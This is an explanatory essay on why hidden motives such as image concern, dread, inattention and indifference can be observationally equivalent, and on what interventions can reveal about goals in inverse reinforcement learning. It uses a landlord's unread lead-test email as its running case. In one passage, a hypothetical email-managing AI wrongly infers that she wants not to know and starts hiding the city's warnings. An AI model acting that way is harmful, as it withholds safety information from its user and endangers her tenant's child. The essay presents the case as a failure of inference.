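# Can hidden motives be told apart? Observational equivalence and interventions in learning human values

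## Declining to look, and the motives that might explain it

Information avoidance means not obtaining available information that is free or cheap, for whatever reason. People leave medical results uncollected, bank statements sealed and reports about farm animals unread. Psychologists and economists have measured how often this happens, but they disagree about why, because several different motives lead to the same behaviour. A motive here is the consideration that leads a person to act as they do. The disagreement also matters to engineers who want to build AI systems that infer what people want from what they do. If two people behave alike but want different things, such a system may serve one of them badly.

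Suppose a landlord, Ruth, rents out the flat where she raised her children. The city tests the water in old buildings for lead, and in March it emails her a link to her building's result. Opening the link is free and takes almost no effort. If the water is high in lead, her tenant and his small daughter are drinking it, and new pipes would cost Ruth several months' rent. By September she has neither opened the link nor replaced the pipes.

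One explanation is image concern, where people avoid information so they can act selfishly while still seeming decent to themselves or others. Ruth suspects that a bad result would oblige her to pay. As long as she hasn't read it, she can keep the money and still think of herself as a fair landlord. Or the explanation could be dread of the pain of knowing bad news. Her children drank that water for fifteen years, and she can't face learning what was in it, even though nothing she does now would change what they drank.

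Ruth may also have been inattentive. The email arrived between two newsletters on a busy day, and she meant to come back to it and had no wish to remain ignorant. Or she may be indifferent, meaning she would act the same way whatever the result said. A kind Ruth could be indifferent because she has already booked a plumber for the winter, and a callous Ruth because she won't pay for pipes however much lead is in the water.

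These four motives aren't the only possible ones, and a person can have several at once. Asking Ruth wouldn't necessarily settle the question, since people can deceive themselves about their reasons. Her case is also hard to interpret because she did nothing. *Healthcare Information Avoidance in the Context of Caring for a Child* separates active avoidance, such as refusing an appointment, from passive avoidance, such as never asking the question, and warns that passive avoidance may be hard to identify without some insight into the person's motivation.

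### The wiggle-room task

Most of the laboratory evidence on image concern comes from one game, which Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) introduced in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. One participant, the chooser, picks option A, which pays the chooser $6, or option B, which pays the chooser $5. A second participant makes no decision and receives either $5 or $1, depending on the chooser's pick and on which of two payoff tables a coin flip selected beforehand.

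| | Conflict table (chooser / other) | No-conflict table (chooser / other) |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 / $1 | $6 / $5 |
| Option B | $5 / $5 | $5 / $1 |

The chooser knows that the two tables are equally likely but sees only their own payoffs, with question marks in place of the other person's. They can click a button to reveal the table for free before picking A or B. A separate baseline group plays the conflict table with all payoffs visible.

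A little arithmetic explains why anyone who cares about the other person should click. Suppose a chooser values each dollar the other person gets at *w* dollars of their own. Under the conflict table B is worth 5 + 5*w* and A is worth 6 + *w*, so the chooser shares if *w* is above one quarter. Under the no-conflict table A is better for both. A chooser who stays ignorant faces an expected $3 for the other person either way, so A wins by a dollar. Looking first and then choosing well is worth 5.5 + 5*w* on average to somebody with *w* above a quarter, against 6 + 3*w* for taking A blind. The gain from looking is therefore 2*w* − ½. It is positive for exactly the people who would share if they knew, and it is zero for everyone else. (It can also be tiny: at *w* = 0.3 it comes to ten cents, which even the bother of a click might cancel.)

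Many people didn't click, though this account predicts they would. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, report that 44% of Dana, Weber and Kuang's choosers never looked. In the baseline, 74% of choosers gave up the dollar and shared, but only 37% did when they could avoid finding out and the conflict table happened to apply. Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people share in the baseline mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

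Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, pointed out more mundane reasons not to click the button, namely that clicking takes effort and delays getting paid. People may also judge a harmful action more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act, which would make leaving the button alone more comfortable. Larson and Capra therefore replaced the screen with two folders, one labelled as revealing the other person's payoffs and the other as not revealing them. Every chooser had to open one of the two, with the same effort and the same wait, and the experimenters could not tell who had picked which. The pattern remained. In the baseline, 78% shared, compared with 22% under the conflict table when they could avoid the facts, and 53% opened the folder that kept them ignorant. This is decent evidence that the effort and delay of clicking do not fully explain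 the pattern, but the experiment had only 54 students, half of them recipients, so the percentages are based on very few people.

### Counting avoiders

*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra, Leib and colleagues, 2023) is a meta-analysis of variants of this task, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. About 40% avoided easily obtainable information about what their choice would do to someone else. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when they simply received it. In their Scientific American article *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, Vu and Leib report that 55% chose altruistically when informed and 39% when they could avoid finding out.

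Rates of ignorance vary widely around the average. Across 14 of the published studies, Grossman and Hua found rates from 16% to 73%, with a median of 44%. They also report that in pilot studies, small changes to the wording of a prompt had large effects on whether people looked. So 40% is a fair summary of what people do in this task as experimenters usually set it up, but a poor guess at how often Ruth leaves her post unopened.

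The figures show that people avoid looking, but researchers disagree about whether they also show image concern. People who stay ignorant nearly always take the six dollars, but this doesn't show that they stayed ignorant in order to take it. Tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, call the conclusion that selfishness mainly drives ignorance "premature", because A is the better option for anyone who doesn't know the table, whatever the reason for their ignorance. Someone who missed the button out of haste will take A, and so will someone who stayed ignorant because they hate weighing their own gain against another person's.

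Vu and Leib have a better argument. They concede that some people may not have clicked simply by accident. But people who chose to look shared seven percentage points more often than people who were given the information without asking. They argue that this gap would not exist if confusion, laziness or indifference were the only causes of ignorance, because those who looked would then be no more generous than anyone else.

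This counts against confusion but not against indifference in the sense used here. A chooser who would keep the six dollars regardless has no reason to press the button, and once such people drop out, those who do look are more generous than average. Indifference alone still fails, because people who would make the same choice with or without the information can't cause sharing to fall when the information becomes optional. But confusion and indifference together reproduce both the fall in sharing and the greater generosity of those who look.

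In a hypothetical group of 100 choosers facing the conflict table, 55 would share if informed and 45 would not. Haste causes 31 of them to miss the button, regardless of how generous they are: about 17 of the would-be sharers and 14 of the rest. Another 9 skip it because they would take the six dollars anyway. The 40 who remain ignorant all take A. Of the 60 who look, 38 share, which is 63%, eight points above the informed group. Overall sharing drops from 55% to 38%. Every one of these numbers is within about two points of what the meta-analysis reports, even though nobody in the example cares about their image.

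The same totals also fit a group with no careless people, in which the 17 would-be sharers skipped the button because doing so gave them an excuse, and the other 23 skipped it to feel better about taking money they were going to take anyway. The headline figures fit both groups equally well. Vu and colleagues correctly read their evidence as consistent with excuse-seeking, but it is also consistent with many other explanations, so experimenters have since tried to separate the motives by changing what is at stake.

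Evidence from outside the game suggests that avoided information isn't always useless to the avoider. In *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior*, Epperson and Gerster studied people in a laboratory and in university canteens and found that ignorance of farming practices raises consumption of meat from intensive farms. People who preferred to avoid the evidence responded to it particularly strongly, though the response disappeared within two weeks. This is evidence that those people weren't indifferent, but it doesn't show whether they were protecting their image or sparing themselves distress.

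### Avoiding news about oneself

Dread as a motive for avoiding information has been studied mostly in medicine. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, had his genome sequenced on condition that the result for a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease be left out. Offer, Oglanova and colleagues (2025) open with his case in *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance*, a meta-analysis covering 564,497 people in 25 countries. They estimate that about 30% avoided medical information or were likely to. The rate was lowest for diabetes, at 24%, followed by cancer at 29% and HIV at 32%. It was higher for two incurable brain diseases, Huntington's (40%) and Alzheimer's (41%). However, the Alzheimer's figure comes from only three studies, and its confidence interval runs from 2% to 81%.

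Dread could explain why avoidance is higher for incurable diseases, but so could indifference, at least partly, because the result changes less of what a patient can do. Anxiety predicted avoidance only weakly (*r* = 0.14), and perceived threat didn't predict it at all. Feeling overloaded with information, which sounds closer to inattention, was a stronger predictor (0.26), and perceived stigma was the strongest (0.36). Dread may still be common, but a refusal to hear medical news, even terrible news, is weak evidence of it until somebody has checked the alternatives.

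### Learning what someone wants from what they do

A value learner is an AI system that infers what a person wants and acts on the inference. Suppose one manages Ruth's email. It has no list of her wishes, so it has to infer them from her behaviour, such as which messages she opens, which bills she pays early and what she deletes. It represents its best guess as a reward function, which formally describes what an agent wants by giving each state or action a number. Ruth's might give a high number to rent arriving on time and a very low one to a child falling ill in her flat.

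In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the system searches for behaviour that scores well on it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system starts from behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. It also needs a planner, which is the process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into behaviour. For each candidate reward function, the system calculates how probable the observed choices would be if the planner used it. It then gives more credence to the candidates that make those choices probable and less to the others.

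A common choice of planner assumes that people usually pick what they value more and slip more often when the options are close. If *d* is the reward Ruth gets from opening the link minus the reward from leaving it closed, then

P(leaves it closed) = 1 / (1 + e^(β*d*)),

where β measures how reliably she picks the better option. Say that β is 1 and that on ten evenings Ruth goes through her inbox and leaves the link closed every time. If she were neutral (*d* = 0), the chance of ten refusals in a row would be about one in a thousand. If she disliked the idea of opening it (*d* = −3), the chance would be about 61%. The system therefore favours the second hypothesis by roughly 600 to 1. It decides that Ruth wants not to know, and it might reasonably start filing the city's messages out of sight.

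That may be kind if Ruth dreads the result, but if she merely overlooked the email, it is close to the worst thing the system could do, and the error came from the planner. If she never noticed the link, she would almost certainly leave it closed whatever she wanted, so the ten evenings provide no evidence about *d*. Indifference can also mislead the system. The formula depends only on β multiplied by *d*, so a very consistent Ruth who can't quite be bothered to click looks the same as a more erratic Ruth with a strong aversion. If her motive is image concern, the right answer isn't obvious, because she would replace the pipes if she knew the result but would rather not know. The system could serve either wish, and its choice would affect the tenant's daughter.

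A value learner can infer less from Ruth's unopened message than from most choices. When someone orders coffee every morning although tea is available, an observer learns something about their preferences. An unopened message might reflect a preference, a lapse or an excuse, and while it stays unopened, the observer can't see what Ruth does after reading the result, which would help most in telling these explanations apart.

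Whether there is a fact about Ruth's motive is a separate question from whether anyone could discover it. Some philosophers would say that the difference between dreading the answer and wanting an excuse consists entirely in what Ruth would do if circumstances changed, for instance if the flat had never been her family's home, or if the city offered to pay for the pipes. Others think the motive is something further that explains those responses. On either view, she may have had a definite reason in March that nobody, whether a psychologist, a machine or Ruth herself, can now recover.

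## What it means for two motives to be observationally equivalent

Economists faced a version of Ruth's problem long before anyone tried to build a value learner. In 1915 Philip Wright noticed that a curve that seemed to show buyers wanting more pig iron as its price rose actually showed how much sellers supplied at each price. As Lewbel recounts in *The Identification Zoo* (2018), demand had been shifting, and the shifts traced out the supply curve. Someone with only the prices and quantities could not have told whether the curve showed supply or demand.

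*The Identification of Structural Characteristics* (Koopmans and Reiersol, 1950) gives a general definition of observational equivalence. It defines a structure as a complete account of some hidden quantities and of how those quantities produce what people can observe. Two structures are observationally equivalent if they generate the same probability distribution of the observed variables.

For motives it helps to make the circumstances explicit. Let *S* be a set of settings in which somebody observes Ruth. Two hypotheses about her, H₁ and H₂, are observationally equivalent relative to *S* if

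P(*b* | *s*, H₁) = P(*b* | *s*, H₂)

for every setting *s* in *S* and every behaviour *b* that the observer records. The claim that image concern and inattention are equivalent is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the settings. Adding settings to *S* can break an equivalence but can never create one. The choice of what to record matters too. Two hypotheses might agree on whether Ruth opens the link and disagree on how long her cursor hovers over it.

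The definition concerns probabilities, so two hypotheses aren't equivalent just because they agree on a short record. Lewbel asks what one could learn from an unlimited amount of the kind of data one has. Koopmans and Reiersol warn that a researcher can always make a hidden quantity look recoverable by assuming away the alternatives, and they insist that assumptions come from prior knowledge of the subject, not from a wish for an answer. The email system made this mistake when it concluded that Ruth wanted not to know, because it assumed that she had noticed the link.

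### Two landlords and a reminder

Suppose the city pays for new pipes in some districts and owners pay in others. Where the city pays, it needs the owner's signature before work can start, so it phones to remind owners to read their results. Where owners pay, it only sends an email.

Carla and Ben each own flats all over the city. Carla is motivated by image concern and leaves a result unread whenever a bad one would cost her money. Ben is merely inattentive and forgets to read his results unless somebody phones.

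| | City phones a reminder | No reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Owner would pay | Never happens (Carla would avoid, Ben would look) | Happens: both avoid |
| City would pay | Happens: both look | Never happens (Carla would look, Ben would avoid) |

We write *G* = 1 when the owner gains by not knowing, *R* = 1 when there is a reminder, and *A* = 1 when the owner leaves the result unread. Carla's rule is *A* = *G* and Ben's is *A* = 1 − *R*. The city's policy is *R* = 1 − *G*. Substituting that into Ben's rule gives *A* = 1 − (1 − *G*) = *G*, which is Carla's rule. Carla and Ben would therefore do the same thing with every result, however many more were added.

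Making Carla and Ben less predictable doesn't help tell their motives apart. If Carla avoids 90% of the results that might cost her money and 5% of the rest, then a Ben who misses 90% of results without a reminder and 5% of those with one will produce the same frequencies.

Because two cells are empty, four yes-or-no rules fit all the observations. Carla's and Ben's are two of them. Another landlord might avoid if either condition holds, because she protects her image and is also forgetful. Yet another might avoid only when she would have to pay *and* nobody has phoned, because a phone call would take away her excuse that nobody had drawn her attention to the result.

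### When more watching would help

Now suppose that a clerk sometimes phones the wrong district, so that one in 200 of the results an owner would have to pay for comes with a reminder. Carla and Ben would act differently on those occasions. Their motives are *not yet separated* until one occurs, but an observer only has to wait. Over 600 such results, the observer has a 95% chance of seeing at least one misplaced call. That is feasible for someone with hundreds of flats, but Ruth has only one. If she gets one result a year, reaching 600 would take her at least 600 years.

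If the clerk never makes a mistake, the two motives are *not separable by watching*. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) study models with yes-or-no variables. They divide the combinations missing from a data set into those that will eventually appear and those that the data source produces with probability zero. More data fills in only the first kind. They also prove that, in the worst case, any learner that only watches has an expected error rate across the possible interventions of at least half the largest disagreement between any two hypotheses that still fit the data. Carla's and Ben's rules disagree in both empty cells, so if those are the cases of interest, a learner that only watches cannot guarantee an expected error rate below 50%.

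The same paper demonstrates this with image-recognition networks trained on 60,000 pictures of three-digit numbers in which the colour of the ink tracked the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new pictures from the same source, but when the experimenters edited a single digit, the networks' answers did not match its shape 26% of the time. Someone who tested the networks only on unedited pictures would have thought that they read shapes perfectly.

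One phone call would distinguish Carla from Ben, but some hypotheses predict the same behaviour whatever anyone changes, so no experiment on behaviour can tell them apart. Suppose Carla avoids results out of image concern, while her sister has some other inner process that reproduces the effects of image concern in every possible circumstance. Philosophers disagree about whether the sisters would have different motives at all.

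Two hypotheses are interventionally distinguishable if they predict different behaviour under at least one intervention. Whether they are distinguishable depends on which interventions count. A good test of whether Ruth dreads her result would be to change the past so that her children never lived in the flat, and then see whether she opens the email. The dread and image-concern hypotheses may well predict different behaviour in that case, but nobody can carry out that intervention.

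### Seeing and setting

A structural causal model makes the idea of an intervention exact. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it as a set of observed variables, a set of background factors from outside the model, a probability distribution over those factors, and one equation for each observed variable. The equation gives the variable's value from some of the other variables and the background factors. For the landlords, it looks like this:

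*G* ← *U* (the district's budget decides who pays)

*R* ← 1 − *G* (the city phones only where it pays)

*A* ← *G* for Carla, or *A* ← 1 − *R* for Ben

The arrows run one way, so the city's budget affects who gets a call, but a call from a helpful neighbour doesn't change the budget. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a constant and leaving the other equations unchanged. For example, do(*R* = 1) means that somebody phones every owner, regardless of who would pay.

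The probability that an owner leaves the result unread can depend on whether we observe a reminder call or make one ourselves. Among owners who already get a call, nobody leaves the result unread, whether the city is full of Carlas or full of Bens, so P(*A* = 1 | *R* = 1) is zero in both cities. If half of all owners would have to pay and somebody phones everyone, P(*A* = 1 | do(*R* = 1)) is one half in a city of Carlas and zero in a city of Bens.

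Changing the money wouldn't tell the two motives apart. Suppose the city takes over the bill in a district where owners used to pay, which is do(*G* = 0). The equation for reminders still holds, so the phone calls change along with the money, and both landlords start reading their results. An observer who knew that only the money had been changed deliberately might conclude that money was the motive for both landlords, which would be wrong about Ben.

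Bareinboim and colleagues use an invented drug to show how misleading observation alone can be. Of the patients who take it, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if officials gave it to everyone, 25% would survive, and if they gave it to no one, 40% would. The figures differ because doctors prescribe the drug mainly to people with a symptom that occurs only in patients naturally resistant to the disease. Those patients do well on the drug, but it harms everyone else.

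### Pearl's three levels

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to develop this framework, sorts causal questions into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). Association concerns what one observation suggests about another, such as whether a shopper who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Intervention concerns what would happen if someone acted, for instance if the shop doubled the price of toothpaste. Counterfactual questions concern how a past event would have gone if something had been different. Pearl argues that experiments can't in general answer counterfactual questions, because nobody can take patients who got a drug and rerun the trial on them without it.

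Ruth's case has a question at each level. The first is whether owners who get reminders tend to read their results. The second is whether Ruth would read her next result if somebody phoned her. The third is counterfactual: whether she would have read the March email if somebody had phoned her in March, which it is too late to try.

A complete answer at a higher level determines every answer at the levels below it. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the reverse almost never holds, a result they call the causal hierarchy theorem. For a given model, a level collapses into a lower one when every model that matches it at the lower level also matches it at the higher. If someone drew a structural causal model at random from any smooth distribution over such models, the probability of getting one with a collapse would be zero. Intervention never collapses into association, because for every model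 there is another that matches it on everything anyone could passively observe but differs on the effect of some intervention.

Causal inference from observation is still possible under the theorem, as Bareinboim and colleagues point out. Much of their paper is about how to do it with the help of assumptions, such as knowledge of which variables can affect which others. An observer who knew that Ruth had read and understood the city's email could rule out some kinds of inattention without intervening. The theorem also guarantees only that *some* question at the higher level stays open, and that question may not be the one that matters.

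The rival model doesn't have to be believable, either. In one that Bareinboim and colleagues use in their proof, every variable depends only on a single hidden factor. For the landlords, this would mean that phone calls don't affect anybody and that some unseen cause produces both the calls and the reading. Few people would worry that this is true of Ben. The table of landlords is more worrying than the theorem because both of its rules describe ordinary people.

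Two models can also predict the same results for every observation and experiment but differ in their counterfactuals. In another of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, half of patients survive with a treatment and half survive without it. In one model, the treatment makes no difference to anyone. In the other, it saves everyone who would have died without it and kills everyone who would have survived. A trial gives the same result in both cases. But a patient who took the treatment and died would have died without it in the first model and survived without it in the second. This difference matters when we ask about one person's motive rather than how common a motive is.

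### What behaviour in one environment can pin down

The hypotheses so far have described people following simple rules. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked how well an observer can predict what an agent that reasons about its actions will do after someone changes its environment. They make three generous assumptions. First, the agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to its own model of the world. Second, the agent is "grounded", meaning its beliefs about the effects of each decision are accurate in the environment where it trained. Third, the observer can see the utility the agent is pursuing and the results of every decision open to it.

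In Bellot and colleagues' main example, a medical AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Patients have a blood pressure of 0 or 1 and come in five equally common types that nobody can observe. In training, treatment 1 works for three of the five types and treatment 0 for two. Someone then proposes using the AI for patients on a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at 1. The example includes two internal models that the AI might have, both of which fit the training data perfectly.

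| Chance of a good outcome | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | The AI prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training, under both models | 0.4 | 0.6 | Treatment 1 |
| Blood pressure held at 1, first model | 0.2 | 0.8 | Treatment 1 |
| Blood pressure held at 1, second model | 0.8 | 0.4 | Treatment 0 |

The disagreement comes from the same kind of gap as in the landlords' table. Only two of the five types ever had a blood pressure of 1 during training, and both models have to match what happened to those two. The other three always had a pressure of 0, so a model can assign them any results under the second drug without contradicting the data.

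The data still narrow the possibilities. Both types seen with a pressure of 1 did well on treatment 1, and one of them did well on treatment 0. Depending on the three unseen types, the success rate under the second drug is therefore between 0.4 and 1 for treatment 1, and between 0.2 and 0.8 for treatment 0. So, as far as the AI can tell, the advantage of treatment 1 is between −0.4 and 0.8. Without any data, it could have been anywhere from −1 to 1. This narrower range still includes zero, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

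Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when such a range excludes a decision. Roughly, the more often the new condition occurred in training, the more an observer can predict. Data from several environments narrow the range further. If the agent learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and the observer doesn't know how it changed, past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision.

Weakening the assumptions widens the range. If the AI's beliefs about its training environment may be off by a modest amount (a total variation distance of 0.1), the lower limit on the advantage of treatment 1 falls from −0.4 to about −0.55. If the AI is pursuing a private measure of health unrelated to the one the observer sees, the limit falls to −1, and the data are useless for this purpose.

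Someone observing Ruth has a harder task in nearly every respect than someone observing the medical AI. The AI's observer knows its goal, and the two models differ only in what the AI believes. Ruth's goal is unknown, and she may also be mistaken about lead or in a hurry. The AI's observer also sees the results of both treatments, but nobody has ever seen what Ruth does after opening one of the city's emails. If even a well-informed and perfectly rational machine is this hard to predict from one environment, ordinary observation is unlikely to show why Ruth hasn't opened the email.

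### Why a difference counts for more than agreement

Suppose somebody phones Carla and Ben about flats where they would have to pay. Ben reads his result and Carla doesn't. Since they behave differently in this setting, their two rules can't be equivalent across any set that includes it. (With less predictable people, we would need repeated calls to be sure the difference wasn't chance.) We learn less from the call about what each motive is. Carla's refusal also fits a landlord who both protects her image and is forgetful. Ben's reading fits a landlord who avoids results only until somebody phones, so it doesn't rule out image concern.

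Even if both had read their results, this would not show that they had the same motive. They might still act differently if the city stopped phoning in the districts where it pays, or if the call came from a tenant. No matter how many tests two people respond to in the same way, one can write down two rules that agree on all of those tests and differ on the next.

Testing can establish only that hypotheses agree within limits. Khanzadeh and colleagues propose a procedure that starts with a list of candidate hypotheses, repeatedly runs an intervention on which the remaining ones disagree, and eliminates those that predicted the result incorrectly. It stops when the remaining hypotheses agree about every permitted intervention below a chosen cost. If the original list included the true hypothesis, every remaining one is then certain to predict those interventions correctly, though they may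 still disagree about interventions above that cost.

The guarantee fails if the true explanation is not among the candidates, and the procedure may not reveal this. Khanzadeh and colleagues tested it on networks that bypassed a component every candidate explanation relied on. Certificates covering interventions on that component could be invalid without any visible sign, although twenty more interventions, chosen at random, refuted 69% of them. The experimenters knew how their networks worked because they had built them, whereas Ruth's motives are hidden. Her four possible motives were never a complete list, so a certificate based on them could fail in the same way.

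## What changing a person's circumstances can and cannot reveal about their goals

The observer can tell Carla from Ben with one phone call because there are only two rules to choose between. A value learner usually has no such list, so it has to consider every reward function that could explain what it has seen. In 2000 the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which reward functions could explain the behavior of an agent that always picks whatever has the highest expected reward, and there are infinitely many.

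Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the theorem for an agent that moves among a fixed number of states. The agent's behaviour is optimal for a reward function R exactly when, for every action a,

(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R lists the reward for being in each state. Pₐ is a table of the chances of moving from each state to every other state after action a, and P is the same table for the agent's usual action. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount γ, a number below 1. The expression (I − γP)⁻¹R equals R + γPR + γ²P²R + …, the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state if it keeps behaving as usual. So the inequality requires that, in every state, the agent's usual action leads to at least as much expected total reward as any other action would if the agent then returned to its usual behaviour.

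Each of these comparisons rules out the reward functions on one side of a flat boundary in the space of possible reward functions, leaving a whole region of candidates. That region always includes every constant reward function, such as the one that gives zero to everything, because a constant satisfies the inequality whatever the agent does. Any action is optimal for someone who doesn't care what happens, so no behaviour can rule out that they don't care.

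### Which ambiguities an experiment can remove

Amin and Singh call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they make the same behaviour optimal in every environment. An environment is everything about a situation except the rewards, which means the states, the available actions, where those actions lead, and the discount. Behavioural equivalence is thus observational equivalence across the widest possible set of settings. Amin and Singh prove that two reward functions are behaviourally equivalent exactly when multiplying one by a positive number and adding a constant gives the other. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equivalent to rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for the same temperatures.

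They call this ambiguity *representational unidentifiability* and consider it superficial. They include the constant reward function in this category because no number of experiments can eliminate it. *Experimental unidentifiability* is a real gap in the evidence. It occurs when two reward functions would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in any the learner has seen so far.

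A small version of Ruth's case shows how a second environment can close such a gap. Suppose Ruth plans perfectly and there are three possible outcomes, all permanent. Here are two reward functions she might have.

| | Result unread | Result read, owner pays for any pipes | Result read, city pays for any pipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minds the cost | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Minds knowing | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When owners pay, both reward functions predict that Ruth will leave the link closed, which she does. Suppose the city pays instead. Opening the link would now let her know without having to pay, so she will open it if she minds the cost but not if she minds knowing. If she opens it, the learner can rule out the second reward function and every other one that ranks not knowing above knowing at the city's expense.

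The learner can use a third environment to measure how much she minds. Suppose the city draws lots to decide who pays after the owner has read the result. Ruth opens the link when her chance of having to pay is low and leaves it closed when the chance is high. If she switches at 30%, then leaving the result unread is worth 0.7 to her, on a scale where reading it and paying is 0 and reading it at the city's expense is 1. The learner can find the switching point by trying 50%, then 25% or 75%, halving the remaining range each time. Ten tries locate it to within a thousandth.

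Amin and Singh's general method does the same for any number of states. The learner uses knockout tournaments to find the agent's favourite and least favourite states, then compares each of the other states with gambles between those two. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of *d*/ε, where *d* is the number of states and ε is the largest error the learner will accept. For 1,000 states and an error of one thousandth, about 30 experiments are enough.

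That number is so small because each experiment reveals what the agent would do in every state, so one round of the tournament can settle 500 matches. A real person makes one choice at a time, and a learner that saw only single choices would need about 12,000 of them by the same method. It would also need the power to make any action lead to any state, which Amin and Singh themselves call unrealistic.

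### Choosing from a limited menu

An experimenter with only a few environments available should start with the most informative one. In Amin and Singh's greedy method, the experimenter chooses the environment that would rule out the most reward functions if the agent behaved in the least revealing way possible. The experimenter then observes the agent there and repeats the process with the remaining reward functions.

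Suppose each of the three outcomes could be worth anything from 0 to 1 to Ruth. Seeing her leave the link closed when owners pay rules out half of the possibilities, and seeing this again rules out nothing more. Having the city pay will rule out at least a third of the rest, and two thirds if she opens the link. The greedy learner therefore asks the city to pay.

Choosing experiments one at a time (the greedy method) works nearly as well as planning the whole series, because an observation never rules out more late in the series than it would have earlier. Amin and Singh prove that the greedy method needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments to come close to the best achievable result.

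One test used a simulated agent in a grid of 100 squares, where the experimenter could build walls but not move the rewards. Changing the walls can reveal how much the agent values one square relative to another. An agent that walks straight to square x may care only about x, or may also like square y, which lies on the way. Suppose new walls leave y four steps away and x eleven steps away, and the agent goes to y and stays there. If each step of delay cuts a reward's value by 20%, then y must be worth at least 0.8⁷ times as much as x, or about a fifth.

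In the test, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The best single-maze method that Amin and Singh tried was off by more than 5 on the worst-estimated square. After 25 mazes, the greedy method's error was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. However, the agent was perfectly rational, and the learning method correctly assumed this.

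### Noisy choices and potential shaping

An agent that makes mistakes can be easier to learn from than one that always takes the better option. Error-free choices show only which option is better, but if the agent errs more often when the options are close in value, a learner can also infer how much better one is. A learner that observes such an agent in only one environment still faces an ambiguity about its goals that no amount of data can remove. Econometricians proved this in 2002 for models of repeated choice, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) explains the argument.

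Give every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential. Then replace the reward *r*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s* with

*r*(*s*, *a*) + Φ(*s*) − γE[Φ(*s*′)],

where *s*′ is the next state and E is the average over where the action might lead. This is potential shaping. At each step the agent gains the potential of the state it is in and pays, at a discount, for the potential of the state it is about to enter. It gets that payment back on arrival, so over time everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which no choice can affect. Two reward functions lead to the same noisy behaviour in an environment if and only if they are related in this way.

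Suppose Ruth's discount factor γ is 0.9 per year, being informed has a potential of 10, and being uninformed has a potential of zero. Opening the link now lowers her reward by 9, and each later year of being informed raises it by 1. A gain of 1 every year, starting next year, is worth exactly 9 today, so the two changes cancel. A Ruth who finds the news very painful to read and mildly comforting to have therefore behaves just like a Ruth who feels neither, and an observer could not learn whether reading the result hurts, however long they watched.

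The two Ruths would behave differently if Ruth were about to sell the flat. Suppose she would own it for only one more year after reading the result, and would stop caring once it was sold. The comfort would then be worth 0.9 and the pain would still be 9, so the first Ruth would almost never open the link, while nothing would change for the second.

Economists often remove the ambiguity by assuming that they already know the reward for one action in every state, which is enough to determine all the others. For Ruth, they might assume that doing nothing is always worth zero. Kang describes such an assumption as a normalization that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. That is fair as long as the environment stays the same. But if doing nothing is worth zero whether or not Ruth is informed, being informed can't be a comfort, and the learner will make the wrong prediction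 about one of the two Ruths when she decides to sell.

### Active experiments in 2026

Observing the agent in different environments is a better solution. Earlier research had shown that two environments can be enough if they differ in the right ways. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose environments when demonstrations are hard to obtain. The learner first tries each available environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment that should most reduce its greatest remaining uncertainty. The paper proves that the loss from acting on the learned reward, even in the worst of the available environments, shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. Having more environments to choose from lengthens the first phase but doesn't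 slow the rate after that.

In a test with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the first phase did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in rotation did after 100. This version often chose mazes in which the agent couldn't reach any of its goals. In those mazes the agent wandered evenly, which showed that it equally valued all the squares it could reach.

Villin and colleagues also show a limit to actively choosing environments. If part of the reward makes no difference to behaviour in any environment the learner can choose, the learner can't estimate that part, however many demonstrations it sees. It will then make errors in any new environment where that part does matter. Ruth's dread of finding out what her own children drank may be an example, since none of the available environments changes where they grew up.

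Passive observation has similar limits when the person is responding to the observer. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) consider a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who adapts to it, such as rangers patrolling a reserve and poachers trying to avoid them. They prove that in some games, a leader who sticks to one policy can't reliably learn enough about the follower's reward to choose a good policy, even with unlimited data. Deliberately varying the policy lets the leader learn enough, with a loss that roughly halves each time the number of interactions quadruples.

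### Wanting to know and planning badly

In all of these results, the learner knows how the agent turns wants into actions, but people are harder to model. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies people who discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward *t* days away has a weight of 1/(1 + *t*). Behavioural research suggests that this fits humans better than a constant γ does. People who discount this way can change their minds merely because time has passed, like someone who buys a gym membership intending to exercise and then goes home instead.

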